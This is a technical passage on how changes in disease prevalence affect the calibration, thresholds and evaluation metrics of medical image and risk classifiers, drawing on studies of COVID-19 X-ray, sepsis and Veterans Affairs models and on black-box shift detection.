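Moving the cut-off to 0.95 prevents three quarters of the wrong decisions, but the classifier then misses two thirds of the diseased patients, which would be undesirable in cancer screening. To choose a cut-off, a clinic has to decide how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one missed case. According to Silva Filho and colleagues, the best cut-off on a calibrated probability is the harm of a false positive divided by the sum of the harms of a false positive and a false negative. If a missed case is as bad as 19 false alarms, the best cut-off is 1/20, or 0.05. A corrected probability of 0.05 corresponds to 0.50 on the old score, so this clinic should keep its cut-off at 0.50 on that score.

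The same cut-off therefore puts a different relative weight on missed cases and false alarms when prevalence changes. At 50% prevalence, flagging scores above 0.50 amounts to counting a missed case and a false alarm as equally serious. At 5%, it amounts to counting a missed case as 19 times as serious as a false alarm, whether or not the clinic intended this.

A threshold chosen to reach a given sensitivity, such as the 95% that Zech and colleagues wanted for their pneumonia network, will still reach it after prevalence changes, as long as the label-shift assumption holds. The clinic may want to change the target, though, if the number of false alarms per detected case becomes too high.

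### Thirty image-classification tasks

Godau and colleagues tested how much an uncorrected prevalence shift harms medical image classifiers. They trained a neural network for each of 30 public tasks, whose images included X-rays, CT and ultrasound scans, endoscopic images, and photographs of skin and the retina. They used the same general settings for every network rather than tuning each one for the best accuracy.

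For each task, the team set aside 30% of the images to represent deployment. The rest were development data, including a test set with equal numbers of images from each class. The team then drew subsets of the deployment images with imbalance ratios from 1 to 10. The imbalance ratio is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. In a two-class task, a ratio of 10 leaves the rarer class with 9% of the images. The team kept the networks the same and changed only the mix of images.

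The calibration error grew as the class frequencies moved away from those in development, which is what the odds rule predicts. The experiment also showed that common ways of recalibrating a network do not fix this error.

The second experiment tested decision thresholds on the 24 two-class tasks. For each deployment subset, the team found the best possible threshold using the true diagnoses, which a clinic would not have. They then measured how much worse a threshold tuned on the development test set performed. Tuned thresholds did not carry over to subsets with a different prevalence. A developer who optimises a threshold on a balanced test set may therefore be optimising it for a prevalence that no clinic has.

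In their third experiment, Godau and colleagues examined whether test results from development predicted performance in deployment. They compared three widely used measures: accuracy, the F1 score (the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity) and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC, the correlation between the classifier's decisions and the true classes).

Without recalibration, deployment results differed from development results by up to 0.18 for accuracy, 0.46 for F1 and 0.32 for MCC. With recalibration, the largest differences were 0.41, 0.35 and 0.27.

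Accuracy moved more after recalibration, although recalibration improves decisions for the new prevalence without making the network better at telling the classes apart. For example, a network that has learned nothing scores 0.50 on a balanced test with two classes. Once recalibrated for a class ratio of 10 to 1, it assigns every image to the common class and is right 10 times out of 11, or 0.91. That difference of 0.41 equals the largest change the team found.

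A change in prevalence can lower F1 and MCC even when a classifier's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If both are 80%, reducing prevalence from 50% to 9% lowers F1 from 0.80 to 0.42 and MCC from 0.60 to 0.40, while accuracy stays at 0.80. A hospital that compared its own F1 with the published one could easily conclude, mistakenly, that the software had deteriorated.

### Recalibrating for a known prevalence

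The usual way to recalibrate a neural network is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw score for each class by a single number, T, before the scores are converted into probabilities. A T above 1 reduces overconfidence. With two classes, it does this by pulling the probabilities towards 0.5. Developers choose the T that makes the probabilities best fit the known diagnoses in a calibration set.

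Temperature scaling cannot correct a prevalence shift. If an image's two raw scores are equal, its predicted probability is 0.5, and dividing both scores by any T leaves it at 0.5. But if the prevalence has fallen from 50% to 5%, the correct probability for that image is 0.05. The correction has to add ln(1/19), or about −2.94, to every image's log-odds, and temperature scaling only divides the log-odds by T.

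Godau and colleagues therefore add a bias term b, in a method they call affine scaling. For two classes, the recalibrated log-odds are

old log-odds / T + b.

They fit T and b together by minimising the log loss on the calibration set, which penalises a low probability for the true class. They weight each case by its class's new prevalence divided by its old prevalence. In the example, a diseased case gets a weight of 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.1 and a healthy case gets 0.95 / 0.50 = 1.9, so the calibration set behaves as if 5% of it were diseased. If the old scores were perfectly calibrated, the best fit would be T = 1 and b = −2.94, which gives the same result as the odds rule. If the network was also overconfident, T corrects that in the same step.

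Recalibration needs both the weights and the bias term. The bias term fits the old prevalence if the weights are left out, and adjusting the temperature T alone does not make proper use of the weights. Of temperature scaling and affine scaling, each tested with and without weights, only affine scaling with weights kept the calibration error close to zero up to an imbalance ratio of 10.

Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, had already found a reason to add a bias term even when prevalence has not changed. On everyday photographs, temperature scaling left a gap between the average predicted probability of each class and that class's true share of the images, even though the test and calibration images came from the same distribution. Methods with a bias term for each class left a significantly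 smaller gap. With two classes, their bias-corrected version of temperature scaling is the same as Platt scaling, an older method that fits a logistic curve to a classifier's scores. A hospital with a diseased-or-healthy classifier can therefore use standard software that allows weighted cases.

Another option is to retrain the classifier on data with the new prevalence. Elkan derives how many healthy cases to add or remove, but argues that changing the balance has little effect on classifiers produced by standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods. He recommends training on the data as they are and then calculating the best decision from the predicted probabilities. His argument predates modern neural networks and does not cover them. For a hospital that buys its software, correcting the outputs is probably the only practical option.

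### Expected cost

Instead of accuracy, F1 or MCC, Godau and colleagues recommend judging a classifier by its expected cost, the average cost of its decisions per patient. With two classes and no cost for correct decisions, it is

EC = C_FN × (1 − Se) × π + C_FP × (1 − Sp) × (1 − π),

where C_FN is the cost of a missed case, C_FP is the cost of a false alarm and π is the prevalence in deployment. The costs need not be in money. Sensitivity and specificity come from the development test set, so a developer can calculate the expected cost at a new site before the site has any diagnoses of its own.

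*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022), which Godau and colleagues cite for this measure, explains how to minimise it. For each patient, the classifier makes the decision with the lowest expected cost given that patient's probabilities, which also minimises the average cost over all patients. With two possible decisions, this rule reduces to the cost-based cut-off described above, so nobody has to tune a threshold. The method also allows more than two decisions, and *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) mentions abstaining as one of them. In a clinic, abstaining could mean asking a second radiologist to read the image.

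In the 30-task study, the expected cost calculated in development was a reliable guide to the expected cost in deployment, unlike the other three measures. The team gave both types of error a cost of 1, which makes the expected cost equal to the error rate, or one minus accuracy. It predicted deployment performance better than ordinary accuracy because the team calculated it with the deployment prevalence, whereas ordinary accuracy uses the prevalence of the test set. Flores and colleagues define a version of accuracy that is also reweighted to the deployment prevalence, which developers could use if they prefer accuracy.

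Recalibrating the scores for the new prevalence lowered the expected cost by an average of 25% compared with using the original scores. A network that had been wrong on 20 of every 100 images, for example, would now be wrong on 15. This is a large improvement for a correction that needs no new diagnoses or retraining. However, this measure counts missed disease and false alarms equally, and as with the hypothetical classifier, total errors can fall while many more cases are missed. The 25% is therefore a poor guide to the benefit for a clinic that considers a missed cancer far worse than an unnecessary biopsy, although the same method would work with costs that reflect this view.

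### A supplied prevalence and a simulated shift

Because Godau and colleagues created every shift by subsampling, the label-shift assumption held by construction. Their results show that the correction works when this assumption is true, but not how often it is true in hospitals. When it is false, the corrected probabilities look just as plausible, so the failure can't be detected from them alone.

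The range of prevalences was also limited. The rarer class in a two-class task always made up at least 9% of the images, whereas fewer than 1% of women in breast screening have cancer. The odds rule still holds at 1%, but there it depends on how well the classifier is calibrated at very high scores. After a fall in prevalence from 50% to 1%, a corrected probability of 0.5 corresponds to an old score of 0.99, and a calibration set may contain few healthy patients with scores that high.

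The team also supplied the deployment prevalence, which a clinic usually has to estimate. To test the effect of small errors, they repeated the experiments with slightly wrong prevalences, drawn at random around the true values. The benefits were similar, but the team does not state how large the errors were, so a clinic cannot tell whether its own uncertainty is within the range tested.

Under the odds rule, if a clinic assumes a prevalence of 10% when the true figure is 5%, an old score of 0.80 becomes 0.31 instead of 0.17. That error is substantial, but 0.31 is still much closer to the correct value than the uncorrected 0.80. The effect depends on the relative error in the prevalence odds, so a mistake of one percentage point is trivial at a prevalence of 50% but roughly doubles the odds at 1%. For rare diseases, even a fairly precise prevalence estimate can leave the probabilities off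 by a factor of two.

When a developer can give only a plausible range for the prevalence, Flores and colleagues propose averaging a classifier's performance over that range. They spread the weight evenly over the logarithm of the odds, because prevalence can differ tenfold or more between populations. With a range from 0.01% to 1%, about half the weight falls below 0.1%. The average helps a developer choose between classifiers, but a hospital still needs a single prevalence to correct a patient's score. Flores and colleagues leave estimating that prevalence while adjusting the predictions to future work.

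*Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), the extended journal version of the 30-task study, keeps the tests of calibration, thresholds and performance measures, and adds the claim that the new prevalence can be estimated accurately and reliably from data. Its workflow uses these estimates in the correction and requires no new diagnoses from the deployment site.

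## Prevalence changes during COVID-19 and in other long-running deployments

Godau and colleagues created the prevalence shifts in their 30-task study by resampling. The COVID-19 pandemic produced real shifts in hospitals where a classifier was already running and staff later confirmed who had the disease. In *A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance of a Chest X-ray Artificial Intelligence*, Sun, Peng and colleagues (2021) followed one such classifier at M Health Fairview, a group of 12 hospitals in Minnesota.

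The classifier gives each frontal chest X-ray a score from 0 to 1 for the likelihood of COVID-19. The team trained it on 2,220 images from patients with a positive PCR test, 36,288 images taken between October 2016 and early March 2020 from patients without the disease, and additional images from public collections. One network first outlines the lungs to focus the classifier on lung tissue. A separate step sets aside about 10% of images as too unusual to score.

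| Period | X-rays | With COVID-19 | Prevalence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation, July 2020 | 7,005 | 1,777 | 25.4% | 0.80 |
| First live week, November 2020 | 683 | 139 | 20.4% | 0.70 |
| Live weeks 8–19, January–March 2021 | 5,335 | 258 | 4.8% | 0.70 |

On 10 November 2020 the hospitals connected the classifier to their electronic records. From then on it scored the X-rays of adult emergency patients and inpatients whose COVID-19 status was unknown or negative at the time. The team counted a patient as infected if a PCR test confirmed the disease within four weeks of the X-ray, and checked every record by hand.

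The July figures are not directly comparable with the live ones, because the live classifier skipped patients who already had a positive test. Sun and colleagues suggest that the classifier might have performed better if it had scored those patients too. Their exclusion could therefore explain some of the fall in AUROC from 0.80 to 0.70, which a change in prevalence alone would not cause. The inclusion rule did not change while prevalence later fell from 20.4% to 4.8%, but the epidemic may not explain the whole fall. Faster positive results from laboratories would also lower prevalence, because fewer infected patients would still have an unknown status when they were X-rayed.

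The AUROC also varied between datasets for reasons unrelated to prevalence. It was above 0.95 on public image collections, which the team considered unrealistic, 0.76 at Indiana University and 0.72 at Emory University. *AI falls short diagnosing COVID-19 in real-world trial* (Morton, 2022) cites the version later published in a radiology journal, which had lower values of 0.72 and 0.66 for the two universities. In that version, the classifier labeled 63.5% of images correctly, compared with 67.8% and 68.6% for two radiologists.

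### What a stable AUROC leaves out

The model's live AUROC had a 95% interval of 0.65–0.75 in the first week and 0.66–0.73 in weeks 8–19. Sun and colleagues concluded that the model had not drifted significantly. A later summary, *Chest Radiograph AI Diagnostic Tool for COVID-19 (M Health Fairview)* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2026), describes the model's performance as stable over 19 weeks "without drift".

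Prevalence fell by three quarters here. Under the label-shift assumption, such a fall lowers the PPV but leaves the AUROC unchanged, because the AUROC measures only how well the classifier ranks infected patients above uninfected ones.

The next table shows how large the effect could have been, assuming a sensitivity and a specificity of 65% in both periods. These hypothetical values are typical of a classifier with an AUROC of about 0.70.

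| Per 1,000 patients | First live week (20.4%) | Weeks 8–19 (4.8%) |
|---|---|---|
| Infected, flagged | 132 | 31 |
| Uninfected, flagged | 279 | 333 |
| Flagged fraction | 41% | 36% |
| PPV | 32% | 9% |
| NPV | 88% | 97% |

At the hospitals, the classifier would have flagged about two uninfected patients for each infected one in November, and between ten and eleven by early 2021. An emergency department that isolated every flagged patient would have filled almost as many isolation rooms as before, mostly with people without COVID-19.

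Sun and colleagues had anticipated lower prevalence. Before the launch, they resampled the July images at ratios of infected to uninfected patients from 1:1 to 1:20 and calculated the area under the precision-recall curve at each ratio. The 1:20 ratio corresponds to a prevalence of 4.8%, the same as the hospitals recorded the following winter.

A stable AUROC also does not show whether scores are still calibrated. Suppose the scores had been calibrated in the first live week, so that four in five patients with a score of 0.80 had COVID-19. In weeks 8–19, the odds of infection among all examined patients were about a fifth of their earlier value. By the odds rule, a score of 0.80 would then have meant a 44% probability of COVID-19, with no change in the AUROC.

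The scores were probably never calibrated to any of these prevalences, because of how the team trained the network. Most networks learn by minimising the average loss over all training images. When only 6% of the images are positive, as in the M Health Fairview training data, a network that can learn nothing from the images does best by giving every patient a score of 0.06. Sun and colleagues instead averaged the loss separately over positive and negative images, and trained the network to reduce whichever average was larger. The number of images in each group then has no effect, and a network that can learn nothing does best by giving every patient a score of 0.5.

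This is a sensible way to stop a network from neglecting a rare disease, but it leaves the scores without a definite "old prevalence" to put into the odds rule. A hospital would have to calibrate the scores on patients with known diagnoses before applying the rule. The study reported discrimination, precision and recall, but not how often patients with a given score were infected. Half of the infected patients in the live study scored about 0.1 or lower, so doctors could not assume that a low score meant a low probability.

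The decision thresholds did not depend on prevalence either. According to the 2026 summary, the team chose each institution's threshold during validation by maximising the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. The index gives equal weight to a percentage point of sensitivity and a percentage point of specificity, although they represent different numbers of patients. Maximising it therefore amounts to treating a missed infection as about four times as serious as a false alarm at a prevalence of 20.4%, and about 20 times as serious at 4.8%. Either weighting is defensible during a pandemic, but the hospitals would have moved from one to the other without deciding to.

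### A precision that rises as the disease becomes rarer

Sun and colleagues seem to report the missing PPV under its usual machine-learning name, "precision". They divided weeks 8–19 into four consecutive periods of about 1,334 X-rays and gave the precision for each. As prevalence fell from 7.1% to 3.5%, precision rose from 0.95 to 0.98.

If sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, falling prevalence would lower PPV and raise NPV. The values are also too high for a PPV. Over the whole period, the reported precision was 0.97 and the recall, normally another name for sensitivity, was 0.45. By the usual definitions, the classifier flagged 116 of the 258 infected patients and about four of the 5,077 uninfected ones, a specificity of 99.9%.

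Such a result is hard to reconcile with the reported AUROC of 0.696. If 45% of infected patients score above almost every uninfected patient, and the other 55% score above an uninfected patient half the time, as they would by chance, the AUROC is 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.5, or about 0.73. It could be as low as 0.696 only if the classifier tended to rank the remaining infected patients below the uninfected ones. The reported AUROC is also about 0.03 too low in each of the four periods.

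The reported precision values make much more sense as NPVs. The table below calculates NPV from the study's prevalence and recall, assuming a constant specificity of 90%. The results match the reported precision in all four periods.

| Period in 2021 | Prevalence | Recall | Reported precision | Calculated NPV | Calculated PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–11 January | 7.1% | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
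| 12–20 January | 5.0% | 0.39 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.17 |
| 21 January–1 February | 3.8% | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.15 |
| 2 February–18 March | 3.5% | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.17 |

On this reading, the PPV over the whole period was about 19%. It did not fall steadily because recall improved in the last period.

Alternatively, the software may have treated "no COVID-19" as the class to be detected. The precision would then again be the NPV, but the recall would be the specificity. Sensitivity would be about 73%, and the PPV only about 6%.

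Both readings are inferences from the published numbers. Sun and colleagues write that a high score was typically correct, which fits a high PPV better than a low one. But a 97% PPV would be extraordinary for a classifier with an AUROC of 0.70 at a prevalence of 4.8%, and they do not comment on it. If the PPV were instead 19%, the reported F1 score of 0.62 would also be wrong, because with a sensitivity of 45% F1 would be about 0.26.

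The mistake matters because an NPV of 97% is unremarkable when few patients are infected. Calling every patient uninfected would have given an NPV of 95% over the same weeks.

The developers of RadGenX, another COVID-19 classifier, calculated its NPV at several prevalences. *Multi center validation of an artificial intelligence system* describes how they trained it on 168,850 chest X-rays and tested it on symptomatic patients from the United States, Italy, Hong Kong and two public datasets. They then resampled the test patients to simulate prevalences from 3.3% to 33.3%. The European Society of Radiology's summary, *AI system for detecting COVID-19 on chest radiographs in symptomatic patients*, reports an NPV above 98.5% at any prevalence below 4.5%.

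A hospital could use that result to decide when a negative X-ray justifies moving a patient to an ordinary ward. At 4.5% prevalence, an NPV of 98.5% means that a negative result lowers the probability of infection from 4.5% to 1.5%. At 33.3% prevalence, the same sensitivity and specificity would give an NPV of about 86%, so about one in seven patients with a negative result would be infected. A rule that is safe between waves may therefore be unsafe at the peak of one. The simulation assumes that infected and uninfected patients each look the same throughout, but their appearance may change in an actual wave.

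### Sepsis alerts

The pandemic also affected programs unrelated to COVID-19. Many hospitals use software that calculates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from vital signs, laboratory results and other records. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared the alerts from a sepsis model in 24 US hospitals before and during the pandemic. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, cite this study as evidence that a widely used model produced more alerts early in the pandemic, which probably disrupted care or wasted emergency response teams' time. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, describe a sepsis model that a hospital had to shut down after its alert rate more than doubled during the pandemic.

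More sepsis is an obvious explanation, since COVID-19 can lead to it, but the increase would have to be very large to double the alert rate. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same, each additional percentage point of prevalence adds less than one point to the alert rate, because the model misses some of the new cases and some of the others would have triggered a false alarm even without sepsis. Prevalence therefore has to rise by more than the original alert rate for the alert rate to double.

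At one of the German hospitals that Cabanillas Silva and colleagues studied, a sepsis model would have produced alerts for 11.9% of hospital stays in 2018, when 1.7% of stays had a sepsis diagnosis. With sensitivity and specificity unchanged, the alert rate could double only if more than 13.5% of stays involved sepsis, eight times the 2018 share. The American models had their own alert rates, but the same arithmetic applies to any model whose false alarms greatly outnumber its true ones.

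The main cause is therefore more likely to be a change in the patients without sepsis. Someone with COVID-19 may be feverish and breathless and have abnormal blood results without meeting the definition of sepsis. If such patients replace people recovering from routine operations, specificity falls and the alert rate rises even at a constant prevalence. Kolla and colleagues suggest that the model may have become less reliable because patients were sicker and more of them died in hospital. Neither change is the same as a higher prevalence of sepsis, and correcting the scores for prevalence would not have removed the extra alerts.

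### Six models at two German hospitals

Cabanillas Silva and colleagues compared alert rates with recorded diagnoses over several years. They built separate models for sepsis, delirium (acute confusion) and acute kidney injury at a community hospital in Nürtingen and at a heart and diabetes centre in Bad Oeynhausen. They trained the models on older records and tested them on hospital stays from 2018 to 2021 in Nürtingen and 2019 to 2021 in Bad Oeynhausen. The records reflected real changes in the patients, but the alerts were simulated retrospectively, so no doctor saw them.

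The table shows two of the Nürtingen models. "Frequency" is the share of stays with a recorded diagnosis of the condition.

| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis: frequency | 1.67% | 1.49% | 1.24% | 1.66% |
| Sepsis: alert rate | 11.9% | 13.1% | 14.7% | 17.2% |
| Sepsis: AUROC | 0.963 | 0.964 | 0.955 | 0.956 |
| Delirium: frequency | 2.18% | 1.92% | 3.17% | 2.63% |
| Delirium: alert rate | 10.8% | 11.6% | 13.4% | 15.4% |
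| Delirium: AUROC | 0.976 | 0.969 | 0.972 | 0.962 |
| Delirium: area under precision-recall curve | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

Sepsis was as frequent in 2021 as in 2018, but the alert rate was almost 50% higher. The alert rate rose even in the two years when sepsis became rarer. Anyone who attributed the increase to prevalence alone would have wrongly concluded that sepsis had risen to at least 7% of stays. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues suggest that the alert rate rose because patients stayed longer and their records contained more observations, which gave the model more chances to raise an alert. The trend had started before the pandemic.

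The extra alerts lowered the highest PPV the model could have reached. Even if it had caught every case of sepsis, its PPV would have been at most 14% in 2018 and 10% in 2021. A fall in prevalence would have had the same practical effect, but prevalence was the same in both years. In Bad Oeynhausen, the frequency of sepsis was stable at just under 4%, and the alert rate was stable at about 13%.

Prevalence accounts for more of the change in the alert rate for kidney injury. In Nürtingen, the frequency of kidney injury rose from 15.0% to 17.6% between 2020 and 2021, and the alert rate rose from 23.5% to 26.6%. The additional cases could explain at most 2.7 of the 3.1 percentage points by which the alert rate rose.

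In the delirium model, the area under the precision-recall curve was highest in 2020, when delirium was most common, and lowest in 2019, when it was rarest. The AUROC hardly changed between those two years. A hospital that monitored only the precision-recall curve might have thought the model had improved greatly during the first year of the pandemic. Some of the longer-term increase in recorded delirium may reflect better recognition, since it occurred at both hospitals and coincided with efforts to detect and treat the condition.

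Before calibration, the models overestimated risk. One reason was that the team had reduced the training data to five patients without the condition for each patient with it, a prevalence of about 17%. For a condition that affects 1.5% of stays, a model calibrated to such data overstates the odds 13-fold, and a predicted risk of 50% should be about 7%. The team corrected the overestimates with Platt scaling on records that kept the hospital's actual prevalence. The resulting alert thresholds were low in absolute terms. In Nürtingen, the sepsis model raised an alert at a predicted risk of 2.67%, and the kidney injury model at 19.97%.

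Calibration later worsened for sepsis and delirium in Nürtingen, and slightly for sepsis in Bad Oeynhausen, but remained stable for kidney injury. To test whether the low frequency of sepsis and delirium was responsible, the team artificially reduced the frequency of kidney injury to that of delirium. Calibration stayed stable, so they concluded that frequency was not the cause. However, they had reduced the frequency in both the calibration and test data. The experiment therefore shows that a model can be well calibrated for a rare condition, but it doesn't test what happens when a condition becomes rarer after calibration, which is when the odds rule predicts an error.

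A similar choice limits their finding that the models remained clinically useful. They measured usefulness by net benefit, which gives credit for detected cases and subtracts a penalty for false alarms. Because net benefit depends on prevalence, they adjusted each year's data to the same prevalence before comparing years, and found no significant difference. This is a fair way to test whether a model itself has deteriorated, but it removes the loss or gain in net benefit that a hospital experiences when prevalence changes.

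### Five years of a Veterans Affairs risk score

The US Veterans Health Administration has outcomes for millions of patients, so it can measure changes over several years that most clinics have to estimate. Its Care Assessment Needs (CAN) algorithm calculates how likely each veteran in primary care is to die or be admitted to hospital within 90 days. Kolla and colleagues applied the 2016 version to the records of about 5.5 million veterans each December from 2016 to 2020, covering 7.2 million different people in all, and checked their outcomes the following March.

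The causal argument for the label-shift assumption is that the disease causes the findings, as pneumonia causes the shadows on an X-ray. This argument does not apply to CAN, which predicts a future event, because a hospital admission in February does not cause the blood results recorded in December. Doctors may also prevent an admission by acting on the score, and a correct warning would then be counted as a false positive. Predictive values are still calculated in the same way.

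The Veterans Health Administration uses the score as a percentile, and several of its offices treat the top 10% of veterans as high-risk. The table gives results at that cut-off, calculated from the published shares of true and false positives and negatives.

| December of | Death or admission within 90 days | PPV | True-positive rate | Average predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.8% | 18% | 48% | 3.7% |
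| 2017 | 3.9% | 19% | 48% | 3.8% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 18% | 47% | 3.9% |
| 2019 | 3.1% | 16% | 50% | 3.9% |
| 2020 | 3.0% | 14% | 48% | 3.7% |

The outcome became about a fifth less common between the first and last years, and the PPV fell by about the same proportion, from 18.3% to 14.3%. Sensitivity was almost the same in the last year as in the first, and the area under the curve was stable. None of the measures changed significantly from 2016 to 2018, while the outcome's prevalence was steady.

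Because the algorithm always flags 10% of veterans, its PPV is the true-positive rate times the prevalence of the outcome, divided by 10%. If the true-positive rate is constant, PPV is proportional to prevalence. The fall in prevalence from 3.76% to 2.97% would on its own have reduced the PPV from 18.3% to about 14.5%, nearly all of the observed drop. The false-positive rate rose from 8.5% to 8.8%, or 18,288 more false positives, because the algorithm still flagged roughly 550,000 veterans as high-risk when fewer people in the population were about to die or enter hospital.

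Kolla and colleagues also attribute the drift to changes in the algorithm's inputs. Nineteen inputs had shifted noticeably by 2020, including telephone consultations, office visits, hospital stays and some laboratory tests. But when they removed the shifted inputs and retrained the algorithm, performance drifted just as much. Together with the arithmetic, this suggests that the lower prevalence of the outcome was the main cause of the drift over the full period.

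Prevalence explains less of the change in the last year, from December 2019 to December 2020. The PPV fell from 15.7% to 14.3%, and about half of that drop came from a lower true-positive rate. The true-positive rate fell from 50.2% to 48.0%, but the 95% interval for that decrease includes zero.

It is also unclear how much of the fall in prevalence was due to the pandemic. Most of it occurred between the winters of 2018–19 and 2019–20. The second of those follow-up periods ended in March 2020, the month the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, so COVID-19 could have affected only its last weeks. Kolla and colleagues list better data, new diagnostic criteria and a different mix of patients among the general reasons an outcome can become rarer. The study's separate pandemic comparison starts from the 2019–20 figures, so it leaves out the largest drop.

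The Veterans Health Administration also tracks how many high-risk veterans have a palliative care visit. Among flagged veterans who had one, the share who neither died nor entered hospital within 90 days rose from 61% in 2018 to 69% in 2020. Kolla and colleagues take this as a sign that the measure had become less reliable, because fewer of the people in it were truly at high risk. That is reasonable for a measure based on 90-day risk, but the visits may still have been useful. A patient may need palliative care for much longer than 90 days, and good care may have kept some of them out of hospital.

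Recalibrating the scores would not have restored the PPV, because the same people would have remained in the top 10%. Kolla and colleagues acknowledge this limit. To restore it, the programme would have to flag fewer veterans, for instance by using a cut-off on the recalibrated probability instead of a percentile. It would then miss more of the veterans who go on to die or enter hospital.

Nobody could have detected the change from the algorithm's summary outputs. The flagged fraction was fixed at 10%, and the average predicted risk was 3.7% in both 2016 and 2020. Even if the label-shift assumption had held exactly, the average would have moved very little. If the 2016 scores were calibrated, their spread implies that veterans who died or entered hospital had an average predicted risk only about 11 percentage points higher than the others, so a 0.8-point fall in outcome prevalence would lower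 the average score by less than 0.1 points.

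## Detecting a prevalence change from classifier outputs

Most image classifiers compare a raw score with a fixed threshold, unlike the Veterans Health Administration's algorithm, which always flags 10% of patients. When prevalence changes, the fraction of cases that these image classifiers flag and the distribution of their scores usually change too.

### How prevalence moves the scores

The flagged fraction is the sum of the true and false alarms, Se·π + (1 − Sp)(1 − π). If prevalence goes from π to π′ and the label-shift assumption holds, the flagged fraction changes by

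(Se + Sp − 1) × (π′ − π).

A classifier with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity flags 23% of patients when prevalence is 5% and 26% when prevalence is 10%. The flagged fraction rises by 0.6 times the rise in prevalence, where 0.6 is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. If a classifier flagged diseased and healthy patients equally often, this factor would be zero and the flagged fraction would not change with prevalence.

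The formula holds at every threshold, so a prevalence change shifts the whole distribution of scores. The shift is largest at the threshold where sensitivity plus specificity is highest. The value of Se + Sp − 1 at that threshold is the maximum Youden index, J.

Lipton and colleagues prove a general version for any number of classes. Under the label-shift assumption, the distribution of a classifier's decisions stays the same if and only if the class frequencies do. The result requires that the development data include every class that occurs in deployment and that the decisions distinguish the classes at least slightly. With two classes, the second condition means only that J is not zero, so even an inaccurate or badly calibrated classifier can detect a prevalence change if there are enough cases.

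### Black-box shift detection

Black-box shift detection turns this result into a statistical test. It treats the classifier as a black box, because it uses only the outputs. The usual version has four steps:

1. Run the classifier on a reference set, which should resemble the data used to validate it, and store the predicted probabilities.
2. Run it on a batch of new cases.
3. For each class, compare the two sets of probabilities with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. This test finds the score at which the share of cases below that score differs most between the two sets. It then calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap that large.
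4. Divide the significance level, usually 0.05, by the number of classes, and report a shift if any class has a p-value below the result. This is the Bonferroni correction, which stops false alarms from accumulating as the number of tests grows.

With two classes, the probabilities add up to one, so both tests give the same p-value and the correction is stricter than necessary.

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared several ways of detecting changes in a classifier's inputs and class frequencies. Statistical tests that used a trained classifier to condense the data performed best overall.

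Under the label-shift assumption, the expected gap in step 3 is J times the change in prevalence. The table gives the prevalence change, in percentage points, at which this gap reaches the 5% significance level with 2,000 reference cases. The test has at least an even chance of detecting a change of that size.

| New cases | J = 0.3 | J = 0.6 | J = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 46 | 23 | 15 |
| 500 | 23 | 11 | 8 |
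| 1,000 | 18 | 9 | 6 |
| 5,000 | 12 | 6 | 4 |

The COVID-19 classifier at M Health Fairview, with an AUROC of 0.70, would have a J of about 0.3. Prevalence there fell by 15.6 points, from 20.4% to 4.8%, so the expected gap is about 0.047. A comparison of the 683 X-rays from the first live week with the 5,335 from weeks 8–19 would need a gap of about 0.055 to be significant, so the test could easily have missed this three-quarters fall in prevalence.

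Prevalence changes are even harder to detect for rare diseases, because the gap depends on the absolute change in prevalence. If prevalence in a screening programme doubled from 1% to 2%, a classifier with a J of 0.6 would produce a gap of only 0.006. The programme would need about 100,000 cases in each set for an even chance of detecting it. Dolin and colleagues recommend the Anderson–Darling test for rare events because it is more sensitive to differences at the extremes of a distribution. Counting only very high scores also helps. If a threshold flagged 26% of diseased and 1% of healthy cases, comparing the flagged fractions in the two sets would reduce the number needed to about 17,000 cases in each.

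### Tests on X-rays, mammograms and retinal images

Roschewitz and colleagues tested black-box shift detection on four image collections, training a separate network on each. They trained two networks to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays (the RSNA pneumonia dataset and PadChest) and one to sort mammograms (EMBED) into four categories of breast density. They trained the fourth to recognise diabetic retinopathy severe enough for referral, using a collection that combined three public sets of retinal photographs from India, France and the United States.

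The mammogram experiments changed the mix of breast density categories, which describe tissue rather than disease, and did not test changes in cancer prevalence. They therefore provide little evidence about whether an output test could detect a change in the prevalence of a cancer that affects fewer than 1% of women.

The team created prevalence shifts by resampling the test images. They also created covariate shifts by changing the proportion of women, the proportion of images from each scanner or, for retinal photographs, the proportion from each source dataset. The reference sets contained 2,000 X-rays, 1,000 retinal images or 1,000 mammography exams with four images each. The test sets ranged from 100 to 1,000 images, and the team repeated each comparison 200 times with new random samples.

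The output test was compared with feature tests, which look for differences between the images themselves. A feature test uses a neural network, called an encoder, to summarise each image as a list of numbers. It then measures the distance between the summaries of the reference and new images. To judge whether that distance could be due to chance, it repeatedly shuffles the images between the two sets and measures the distance each time.

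| Change | Output test detected | Feature tests detected |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence, all collections | more than any feature test | under 50% on average |
| Proportion of women, chest X-rays | under 5% | 85% with 250 images, 100% with 1,000 |
| Scanner mix, 250 mammography exams | about 25% | at least 80% |

The feature results for the proportion of women come from self-supervised encoders, which learn from images without labels. Encoders trained to recognise labelled categories did worse, and even with large test sets they missed a fall in the proportion of women from 44% to 25% in the RSNA images. The scanner result excludes an encoder with random weights.

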